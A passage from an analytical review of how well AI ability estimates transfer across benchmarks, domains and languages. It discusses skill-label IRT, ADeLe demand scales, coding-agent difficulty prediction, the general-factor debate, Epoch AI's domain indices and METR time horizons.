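In the harder test, they fitted the abilities on one benchmark and predicted another. They used the mathematics questions from MMLU (748 items) and from its harder successor MMLU-Pro (1,351 items), both multiple-choice, and MATH500, a set of 500 problems without answer options. The three benchmarks make six ordered pairs:

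| Abilities fitted on | Items predicted | Average AUC | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| MATH500 | MMLU | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MMLU | MATH500 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Results for single models range from 0.77 to 0.86, and moving to another benchmark lowers them by only 0.01 to 0.06 on average. The standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report are mostly under 0.008, but they measure only the variation between repeated runs. The differences between models and between pairs are several times larger.

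In the first two rows of the table, some target items may repeat questions whose answers helped set the ability estimates. MMLU-Pro's developers took many of its questions from MMLU and added more answer options, and Zhang and colleagues don't report checking for questions that appear in both. Any overlap probably explains little of the result, because the four pairs that include MATH500 still average between 0.79 and 0.83.

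The single-ability baseline scores 0.5 by construction, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 shows only that the skill labels help predict which items a model will get right. A fairer baseline would still give each model a single ability, but would use the same labels to predict each item's difficulty.

### Skill profiles or item difficulty

The labels might help predict results because they match each model's particular strengths to the items that need them, as Zhang and colleagues intend, or simply because they identify items that are hard for every model. Per-model AUC can't distinguish between these explanations, since either could produce a high score.

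Suppose Model M has abilities of 0.9 in arithmetic, 0.6 in geometry and 0.3 in number theory, while Model N has 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the network weighs the three skills equally, both profiles rank the arithmetic items highest and the number theory items lowest, so swapping the profiles would not change either model's AUC. A swap could change the AUC only if the models' strengths came in a different order, for example if N were better at number theory than at arithmetic.

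A simple test would be to shuffle the profiles among the 41 models and recalculate the AUCs. If the average fell from 0.82 to 0.65, most of the predictive power would come from knowing each model's own strengths. If it fell only to 0.81, the 35 abilities would mostly be a measure of item difficulty. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test, although it needs no new data.

They do offer other evidence that the profiles are real. For each skill, they ranked the models by estimated ability on each benchmark and compared the rankings across benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.66. Of the 19 skills with more than 10 items in all three benchmarks, 14 had a correlation above 0.5 in every pair of benchmarks.

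Differences in general strength could produce the same figures. The 41 models range from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, so the strongest would rank near the top on almost any mathematical skill. If each ability estimate correlated with general strength at 0.81 and was otherwise noise, two estimates of the same skill would correlate at 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues would need to show that algebra estimates from one benchmark agree better with algebra estimates from another than with geometry estimates from another.

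The labels look uneven. The language model marked "synthesis and evaluation" as necessary for about 60% of the 2,599 items. It never marked "procedure execution", defined as carrying out computational steps accurately, although almost any mathematics test requires it. MATH500 also has no items labelled as needing integral calculus or statistical inference, while MMLU-Pro has 113 and 99, respectively. A fit on MATH500 therefore provides no evidence about either ability, and its predictions for those MMLU-Pro items must depend on their other labels. The average AUC for that pair of benchmarks is still 0.82, which is easier to explain if the labels mainly indicate difficulty.

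### A separate list for each science

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to the physics, chemistry and computer science questions in MMLU-Pro:

| Subject | Skills | Items | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 27 | 1,299 | 0.79 |
| Computer science | 12 | 410 | 0.78 |
| Chemistry | 58 | 1,132 | 0.77 |

They describe this as generalization across domains, but they wrote a new skill list and fitted new abilities for each subject. The results show that the procedure works outside mathematics, but not that a model's mathematical abilities predict its physics results, because the physics predictions didn't use those abilities.

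The lists would allow a test of whether ability estimates transfer. The physics list includes "vectors and calculus tools", and the mathematics list has separate entries for vectors, differential calculus and integral calculus. An analyst could take a model's estimated calculus abilities from the mathematics fit and check whether they predict its results on physics problems better than its general strength alone does.

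### Demands on a scale from 0 to 5

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how much algebra an item needs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published version 2026) grades how much of each skill an item demands. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general skills such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess will fail.

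The levels are meant to be logarithmic. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can answer correctly, which means roughly 3 in 1,000 people can. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Adding a model to the study doesn't change any other model's score, because a written rubric sets the difficulty, whereas IRT infers it from other models' answers.

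The ratings also show why a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. In the preprint, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other skills. A forecaster who used a "reasoning" ability estimated from this exam to predict results on another reasoning test would be relying on an estimate that mixes several skills.

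For ADeLe's main predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each of 15 AI models instead of using the ability profiles. Each predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It takes an item's 19 ratings and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. The table compares these predictors with ones that use other information. Each figure is an average of per-model AUCs, with more weight given to more accurate models.

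| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as an average of word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

All four predictors do worse on new benchmarks, but predictions based on the ratings worsen less than predictions based on the text. Word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers, work well on familiar tasks but slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks. The predictor using them had apparently learned links between wording and success that held only in the training benchmarks. Since all the predictors started from the same questions, this comparison is good evidence for describing demands in general terms. The ratings also gave more realistic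 probabilities, with an average calibration error on new benchmarks of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned language model.

The last row supports the difficulty explanation. Three numbers that don't measure knowledge of mathematics, law or chemistry are enough for an AUC of 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Long, unusual items that are hard to guess tend to be difficult for any model. Zhou and colleagues also trained one predictor for all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input, and it did about as well as a separate predictor for each model. Running it without the name would show how much of its accuracy comes from difficulties that all the models share.

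The drop on new benchmarks also varied by model. GPT-4o's AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new ones, while the reasoning model o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to having too few very hard items, which gave the strongest models' predictors few failures to learn from, and to combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks didn't cover.

One of their simpler predictors does use ability estimates. It applies the one-parameter formula to each ability and the matching demand, then combines the 18 results with the chance of guessing correctly. Averages that lean toward the lowest values worked better than an ordinary average. For example, if a model has a 90% chance on one skill and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean, one of the alternatives they tried, is 30%. That such averages worked better suggests that strength in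 one skill often can't make up for weakness in another, although the usual multidimensional formula assumes it can.

Zhang and colleagues' figures look surprisingly high next to ADeLe's. Their yes-or-no labels, which carry no information about difficulty, reached about 0.85 within single mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 0.84 ADeLe reached with graded ratings across 20 benchmarks. ADeLe's items should have been easier to put in order, because they vary more in difficulty than items from one mathematics test. The labels may suit mathematics unusually well, but another group needs to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

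### Difficulty predictions for coding agents

Ge and colleagues use a model close to the fairer rival described above. It gives each coding agent a single ability and uses a task's description only to predict the task's difficulty. Testing an agent on one popular coding benchmark costs several hundred dollars, so benchmark designers have reason to want such predictions.

The method has two stages. An ordinary one-ability IRT fit first estimates the abilities of agents and the difficulties of tasks from past results. A linear regression then learns to predict the difficulties from features of the tasks:

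predicted difficulty = w1f1 + w2f2 + … + wnfn + c

For a new task, the one-parameter formula uses the predicted difficulty in place of the missing one. This builds on a 2025 method by Sang Truong, Yuheng Tu and others, which predicts a question's difficulty from its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Ge and colleagues also use embeddings, but they add scores from language models, which rate each task on 15 criteria, such as how complex the required fix is and how easily someone could verify it.

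On coding tasks, predictions improved when the criteria drew on more than the problem statement. On SWE-bench Verified, criteria based only on the problem statement gave an AUC of 0.79. Adding information about the existing code, the tests and the reference solution raised it to 0.85. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, adding the reference solution alone raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77. These AUCs pool the results of many agents, so they aren't comparable with the per-model figures from Zhang and colleagues or ADeLe.

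Because an agent's ability depends partly on its scaffold, the software around the language model, Ge and colleagues split it into two parts and add them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)))

If a language model with an ability of 1.2 runs in a scaffold that adds 0.3, the agent has an ability of 1.5 and a 50% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1.5. In a scaffold that subtracts 0.2, the same language model has a 38% chance.

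Splitting each agent into a language model and a scaffold makes it possible to link leaderboards that have few agents in common. Two leaderboards may never list the same pairing, but they often share language models or scaffolds separately, and these shared parts put the tasks on one scale. The split also allows predictions for new pairings of language models and scaffolds already in the data. On two benchmarks, the AUCs for such pairings were 0.93 and 0.92, slightly below the 0.95 and 0.94 of a fit to all the answers. The method can't make predictions for a language model or scaffold that is missing from the data.

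These results don't establish that the two abilities combine by addition. When Ge and colleagues predicted held-out answers, adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, barely above the 0.937 from using only the larger or only the smaller. They also warn that the simple split may stop working as developers train language models for particular scaffolds.

The hardest test leaves out a whole benchmark. Ge and colleagues fitted the abilities and the difficulty predictor on three coding benchmarks, then predicted results on the fourth:

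| Method | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's past success rate | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Difficulty predicted from embeddings | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty predicted from scored criteria | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Difficulty predicted from both | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Fit that includes the actual results | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The scored criteria close a little over a third of the gap between the simple baseline and the fit that used the answers. As with ADeLe, general descriptions transfer better than raw text. Adding embeddings to the criteria helps a little when the new tasks come from a familiar benchmark, but makes predictions less accurate when the benchmark is unfamiliar, as it is here. All four benchmarks involve programming, so this is transfer to new items within one domain.

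The improvement comes entirely from better estimates of difficulty, because each agent has a single ability across all tasks. Skill descriptions can therefore be useful even if skill profiles add nothing. Whether a profile would improve these predictions further is still unknown, and finding out would take a direct comparison on the same tasks.

### Predicting the score itself

A high AUC on a new benchmark doesn't guarantee an accurate score prediction. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can predict a model's score on a benchmark from a written description of it. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test, leaving out its name and any results. GPT-5 then estimated each score.

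The predictions were off by an average of about 15 points on both older and newer results. Predicting the overall average every time gave errors of 21 points on the older results and 23 on the newer ones. The newer results came from papers published after GPT-5's training data ended, so memory of published scores is unlikely to explain the accuracy. In a small trial, seven doctoral students averaged 19.6 points of error on 140 predictions, slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the average.

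An error of 15 points is more than twice the 6 or 7 that Krumdick and colleagues reported for calibrated tasks, although the two studies used different tests and models. GPT-5 was better at comparisons. When two parts of the same benchmark differed only in content, it picked the higher-scoring one much more often than chance, especially when the gap was large. This could help a designer choose between draft benchmarks. But Park and colleagues predicted scores for only two closely related models, so their study mainly measures how well GPT-5 can judge a test's difficulty. It provides little evidence about whether a description can be used to predict which of two different models will do better.

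## The case that shared progress explains the correlations

Every method so far depends on scores on different benchmarks rising and falling together. Some researchers suspect that this pattern results less from how AI models work than from how companies build them and how analysts compare them. Developers try to improve everything at once, so a new model usually beats its predecessors at mathematics, coding and science, even if each gain took separate work. Analysts then compare weak old models with strong new ones, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate. If these researchers are right, ability estimates transfer only while both conditions hold. The estimates could fail to transfer when a developer stops investing in one skill, or when a buyer is choosing among models released in the same month.

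### How closely benchmarks agree

The median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI cites for its index comes from 15 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One sentence in the write-up swaps these figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter gives them in this order.) Model rankings were therefore almost as similar across categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within a single category.

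In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also found, across 53 models, that rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as rankings on tests of the same capability. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely between tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, than between tests that shared a subject. A single general ability would produce this pattern, but so would developers working to improve models on every subject at once.

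Epoch AI warns that many of its correlations rest on few models. With only five, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.98. It also warns that wide gaps in release dates inflate correlations. METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2 XL (2019), but Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on other benchmarks.

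### Two unrelated skills with a correlation of 0.82

A small example shows how much the range of models can affect a correlation. Suppose four models come out every year for five years. The typical score in both mathematics and coding is 20 in the first year and rises by 15 points a year, reaching 80 in the fifth. In each subject, every model scores 10 points above or below its year's typical score, and each year's four models cover all four combinations. In the third year, for example, one model scores 60 in both subjects, one scores 40 in both, one scores 60 in mathematics and 40 in coding, and one scores 40 in mathematics and 60 in coding. Among models from the same year, mathematics and coding scores are therefore uncorrelated.

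| Models compared | Correlation between mathematics and coding |
|---|---|
| All five years | 0.82 |
| Three consecutive years | 0.60 |
| Two consecutive years | 0.36 |
| One year | 0 |

The typical scores for the five years have a variance of 450, which both subjects share. Differences within a year add a variance of 100 to each subject but are unrelated between subjects. The correlation is therefore 450 / (450 + 100), or 0.82. Over three years the shared variance is only 150, so the correlation is 150 / (150 + 100), or 0.60.

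A straight line fitted to all 20 models predicts coding scores from mathematics scores with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 13.5 points. Predictions based only on the year of release are more accurate, with an error of 10 points. The line is also misleading among models released in the same year. For a third-year model that scored 60 in mathematics, it predicts a coding score of 58, but such models average 50 in coding.

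### Removing release date and size

Real models could resemble this example, or they could also share a general ability that looks stronger than it is because of the range of models compared. One way to find out is to remove the effect of release date and see how much agreement is left. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025), a study of how models' design relates to their scores, found that release date and model size were the two strongest correlates of benchmark performance. Release date is also a proxy for other changes, such as the growth in training text from about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first LLaMA model to about 15 trillion for models released in 2024.

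Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in single benchmarks. Among 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, removing the trend lowered the first principal component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. For five benchmarks, these shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.87 and 0.71. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, an average over a larger set of benchmarks. Even with the trend removed, models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

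Zhu (2026) did a similar analysis in *One Capability or Many?*, using 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a July 2026 leaderboard. Release date explained about half the variance in the leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. With one row per model, the drop was 24 points.

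Zhu's prediction test is more decisive. Zhu predicted held-out scores on each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance in those scores, while a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. Release timing alone clearly can't account for the agreement between benchmarks, at least on calibrated targets like these.

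Size and spending could also explain part of the correlations. A developer may release a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one in the same week, and the small one will usually be worse at nearly everything. When Kearns adjusted scores for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. But these adjustments can remove too much. Zhu points out that newer models are more capable, so the component that changes with release date includes real improvement. If a single underlying ability had grown steadily for five years, adjusting for date would remove most of the evidence for it.

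Two benchmarks can also rank models quite differently even when a single component explains most of the variance in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found a component that explained 95% of the variance across tasks. Yet two benchmarks that both test vulnerability scoring ranked the same 10 models with a Kendall's τ of only 0.29. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so these two agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For two tests of attributing attacks to hackers, τ was 0.24. Differences in the benchmarks' scoring rules may explain part of the disagreement.

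### Coding and science scores at the frontier

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, with scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for 34 models from 10 laboratories. The models came out between June 2024 and March 2026. The correlation was 0.72, and the fitted line was

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

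A model that scores 80 in coding has a predicted science score of 87.4. The 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either way, from about 71 to above the maximum possible score. The typical error was 8.2 points, compared with about 12 for always guessing the average science score, so knowing the coding score reduces the error by a little under a third.

Most of that benefit comes from the older and weaker models. Among the 17 models in Amin's table that scored at least 74 on SWE-bench Verified, the correlation is only 0.21. Their science scores typically fall 4.9 points from the fitted line and 5.0 points from their own average, so the coding score barely helps predict them. This result is fragile because the 17 models' coding scores span only 6.5 points. Dropping Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had an unusually low science score, raises the correlation to 0.48. The line also did somewhat better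 than the earlier group's average at predicting the scores of five models released after Amin's cutoff, missing by an average of 2.0 points rather than 3.0.

The errors also differ by laboratory. In Amin's main set of models, Google's science scores averaged 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it. When Amin fitted the line without a laboratory's models and then predicted their science scores, the average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic. Each extra coding point went with 1.15 extra science points at Google but only 0.23 at DeepSeek.

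Within each laboratory that had at least four models, the correlation was above 0.87. Amin takes this as a sign of something in each laboratory's training methods beyond the effect of scale. But one laboratory's releases over two years also resemble the imaginary example, because each major release is meant to improve on the last in both subjects. The shared-progress view would therefore also predict high correlations within laboratories.

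The same model can have different positions relative to the line at different settings. Amin lists GPT-5.4 with the same coding score at two settings, but its science score is 84.2 at the standard setting and 92.0 at the setting that uses more computation. A forecaster would need to know both the model and the setting.

### Deep and contingent explanations

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham looked for variation in the ECI's data that general capability doesn't explain. The analysis included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first principal component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the main benchmarks.

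The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave positive weight to tests in which models operate a computer or work through long tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham couldn't interpret it until a colleague noticed that the pattern matched Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Missing scores were estimated from similar models, which may have exaggerated this split, since a missing Claude score would often be based on other Claude models. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, and Burnham thinks Anthropic intended it.

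Burnham uses this result to distinguish two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so benchmark scores look much the same as in the deep world.

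The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text, beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because work on coding agents did not also make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this. Neither is conclusive, because a company might buy training data for accounting and find that it improves legal work as well.

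In the deep world, an ability estimated from mathematics and coding should help predict results in a field that no developer has worked on, whereas in the contingent world it should help only in fields that developers have also been improving. Burnham suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill still follow the general component. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures of generalization look more common than they are.

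### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's reply

Psychologists have argued about the same question for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated and proposed general intelligence, or g, as the cause. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a review of the research on people, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and most psychologists treat it as a cause of test performance. But g could instead be a consequence of test performance, a summary of the scores that doesn't correspond to anything in the mind. Krakauer calls the statistical regularity "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g".

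Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations don't require a general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes his model as a sampling theory. In this model, the mind has a great many small processes, and each test draws on some of them. Any two tests will share some processes, which is enough to make their scores correlate.

Suppose performance depends on 100 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance. One test draws on 81 of them and another on 64, both chosen at random. The tests will share about 52. The correlation between them is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or 52/72 = 0.72. A single general factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the square roots of 0.81 and 0.64, would give the same correlation. The two explanations match on average for any number of tests, so a one-factor model would fit very well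 even though none of the 100 abilities is general.

Comparing AI models of the same age and size can help distinguish Thomson's model from the shared-progress view. Test scores should still correlate among these AI models if the tests draw on overlapping abilities, as in Thomson's model, but not if the scores correlate only because developers improve separate skills together. The agreement that Krakauer, Zhu and Kearns found after their adjustments therefore counts against a pure version of the shared-progress view, but it fits Spearman's and Thomson's models equally well.

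A new benchmark that tests a narrow set of abilities is harder to predict under Thomson's model than under Spearman's. A test that draws on 4 of the 100 abilities would have a loading of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.18 with the test that draws on 81. Broad tests would be much easier to predict from one another. Language models may also overlap because, as Krakauer notes, they learn from many of the same internet texts. Two models could therefore have similar patterns of success whatever their internal mechanisms.

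### Giving every model the same preparation

The strongest reply to the shared-progress view is an experiment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). Some models are better prepared for a benchmark than others because their training included more material like it. The researchers removed this difference by fine-tuning (further training) every model on the same examples from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. They did this for 61 open models on each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

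| | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the extra training and 88% after it. A set of open-ended factual questions had agreed least with the other benchmarks, and its average τ with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

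This is difficult to explain if the correlations come only from developers preparing their models for everything. Equal preparation should have removed much of the difference between models, and the rankings should have agreed less. They agreed more, so the models must have differed in something that the extra training did not equalise and that mattered on nearly every test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call this "model potential" and found that it was present before the fine-tuning. Among models without instruction tuning, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning tended to do better on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78.

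But one dominant component could reflect hundreds of separate abilities that all improved with more computation. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold range, and their scores on the first component rose with the computation used in their original training. In the earlier example with two unrelated skills, halving the 10-point differences within each year would raise the five-year correlation from 0.82 to 0.95 without connecting the skills. Fine-tuning could have raised the correlations in a similar way, by shrinking the differences in preparation while leaving the differences in scale. Restricting the analysis to Qwen models doesn't rule this out, because they still ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. A better test would be to fine-tune models originally trained with about the same amount of computation.

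The result also describes how models compare after special training, while most forecasters want to know how models will perform as released, which is usually what customers need too. Before that training, τ averaged only 0.52. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests and the models were small and open, so the experiment is weak evidence about large commercial models working as agents. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a later theoretical paper, proves that equal tuning can lead to rankings by models' underlying quality even when developers try to game the test. The proof assumes that each model has such a quality, so it isn't evidence that one exists.

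Whether models are equally prepared also depends on the training examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose an alternative that needs only one example with a known answer. The model is trained first on that example, then on the benchmark's own questions, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The choice of example changed the MATH500 score by less than a point, and the method also brought rankings on different mathematics benchmarks closer together.

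Wang and Heckel then applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other groups had trained to reason better. Those versions had reported scores averaging 27 points higher than the original's, but the gap almost vanished once every model had the same practice. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning had come from familiarity with the kind of test. Only a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead after equal practice, which suggests that some later training does more than prepare a model for a particular format.

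## Whether estimates survive a change of domain, language or behaviour

The four views lead to similar forecasts as long as a new benchmark resembles the old ones. The forecasts diverge when the new benchmark covers another field, contains the same questions in another language, or tests how a model behaves instead of what it can do.

### Measurement invariance

Ability estimates can be compared across groups, languages or settings only if every item keeps the same difficulty and slope in each. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance.

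Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0 in English. A translator renders the first one well in Swahili but replaces a common word in the second with an obscure one, which raises its difficulty to 2. An AI model has an ability of 1 in both languages.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average | Ability estimated with English difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| Swahili | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0 |

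An analyst who keeps the English difficulties will conclude that the model is a full unit weaker in Swahili. That estimate will be too low for every well-translated item. On an item with a difficulty of 0, for example, it gives a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 73%. A forecaster who relied on English results would predict a Swahili score of 73% and see 50%.

A change in an item's slope distorts comparisons between models. If item 2 keeps its difficulty of 0 but its slope falls from 1 in English to 0.25 in Swahili, a model of ability 1 goes from a 73% chance of answering correctly to 56%, and a model of ability 3 goes from 95% to 68%. Although neither model has changed, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 22 points to 12.

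If both items had become one unit harder, the results would look the same as if ability had dropped by one unit. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so the answers can't show which of the two changed. The analyst has to hold something fixed, and studies of domains and studies of languages differ in what they fix.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

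Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates models' capabilities separately in mathematics and software engineering. For each domain, it uses the general index's benchmarks in that domain and keeps their difficulties and slopes from the general fit. It then re-estimates every model's capability by least squares, using only the model's scores on those benchmarks.

For example, on a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a general ECI of 155 has an expected score of 62%. If it scores 73%, and does similarly well on other mathematics benchmarks, its mathematics ECI will be about 160. Epoch AI uses these two ECI values to explain that the model does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere. The gap between the two indices also indicates the error in a forecast based on the general ECI, which in this case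 would be 11 percentage points too low.

Some of these gaps will be noise. A model needs only two benchmarks in a domain to get an index for that domain. The 90% interval comes partly from resampling the model's benchmarks with replacement, and two benchmarks allow only three different samples (both of them, or either one counted twice).

Cybersecurity needed a different procedure because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, which left few difficulties and slopes to hold fixed. Epoch AI therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, used its older least-squares method to refit all the benchmarks together, and took the difficulties and slopes from that joint fit. Before then, a general ECI alone could not have predicted scores on those 34 benchmarks because their difficulties and slopes had not been estimated. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos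 Preview, now have a cybersecurity index but no general one.

The indices can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software. Epoch AI rescales each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the general index. If mathematical ability had grown twice as fast as general ability between those two models, the mathematics index would still show a gain of 20 points. Undoing the rescaling wouldn't fully recover the difference, because the general fit gives each model a single capability value. If every model improved unusually fast in mathematics, the fit would represent this as steeper slopes for the mathematics benchmarks.

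The rescaling also means the two anchor models can't have a measured strength or weakness in any domain. If GPT-5 is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, other models will tend to look worse at mathematics than they are. Epoch AI says the indices can still reveal a one-off jump, or a family of models that goes from underperforming in a domain to overperforming.

### Time horizons outside software

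A comparison of levels between domains needs a unit from outside the benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses the time a task takes people. It applies this formula to nine benchmarks:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and β is a slope. This is an IRT formula with log₂h as the ability and log₂t as the difficulty.

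The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or using websites. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and β is 0.6, about the average in METR's software tasks. A forecaster who used the software horizon to predict success on a 10-minute computer-use task would estimate an 88% chance, when the true chance is 20%.

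That is a very large error, but it may be easy to correct. METR found that computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others, roughly two years behind. If the gap stays constant, results from a few earlier models are enough to show that a minute of human computer work is harder for AI than a minute of human programming, and the forecaster can raise the difficulties accordingly. Self-driving would be harder to correct for. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. Over that time, a horizon that doubles every 4 months grows 32-fold, so the gap between the two would widen 16-fold. (Tesla's software is a separate system, so this is a comparison of fields rather than of one model's abilities.)

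METR could not estimate a meaningful horizon for video understanding because longer videos were barely harder, which put the slope close to zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Programming problems on LiveCodeBench had a slope much steeper than 0.6. Measurement invariance therefore failed for slopes as well as difficulties.

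The computer-use gap is the least certain of these figures. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, its main computer-use benchmark, and had to assume the slope. OSWorld's developers also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better tools might fix without improving reasoning. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image. The measurements date from early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

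### The same questions in other languages

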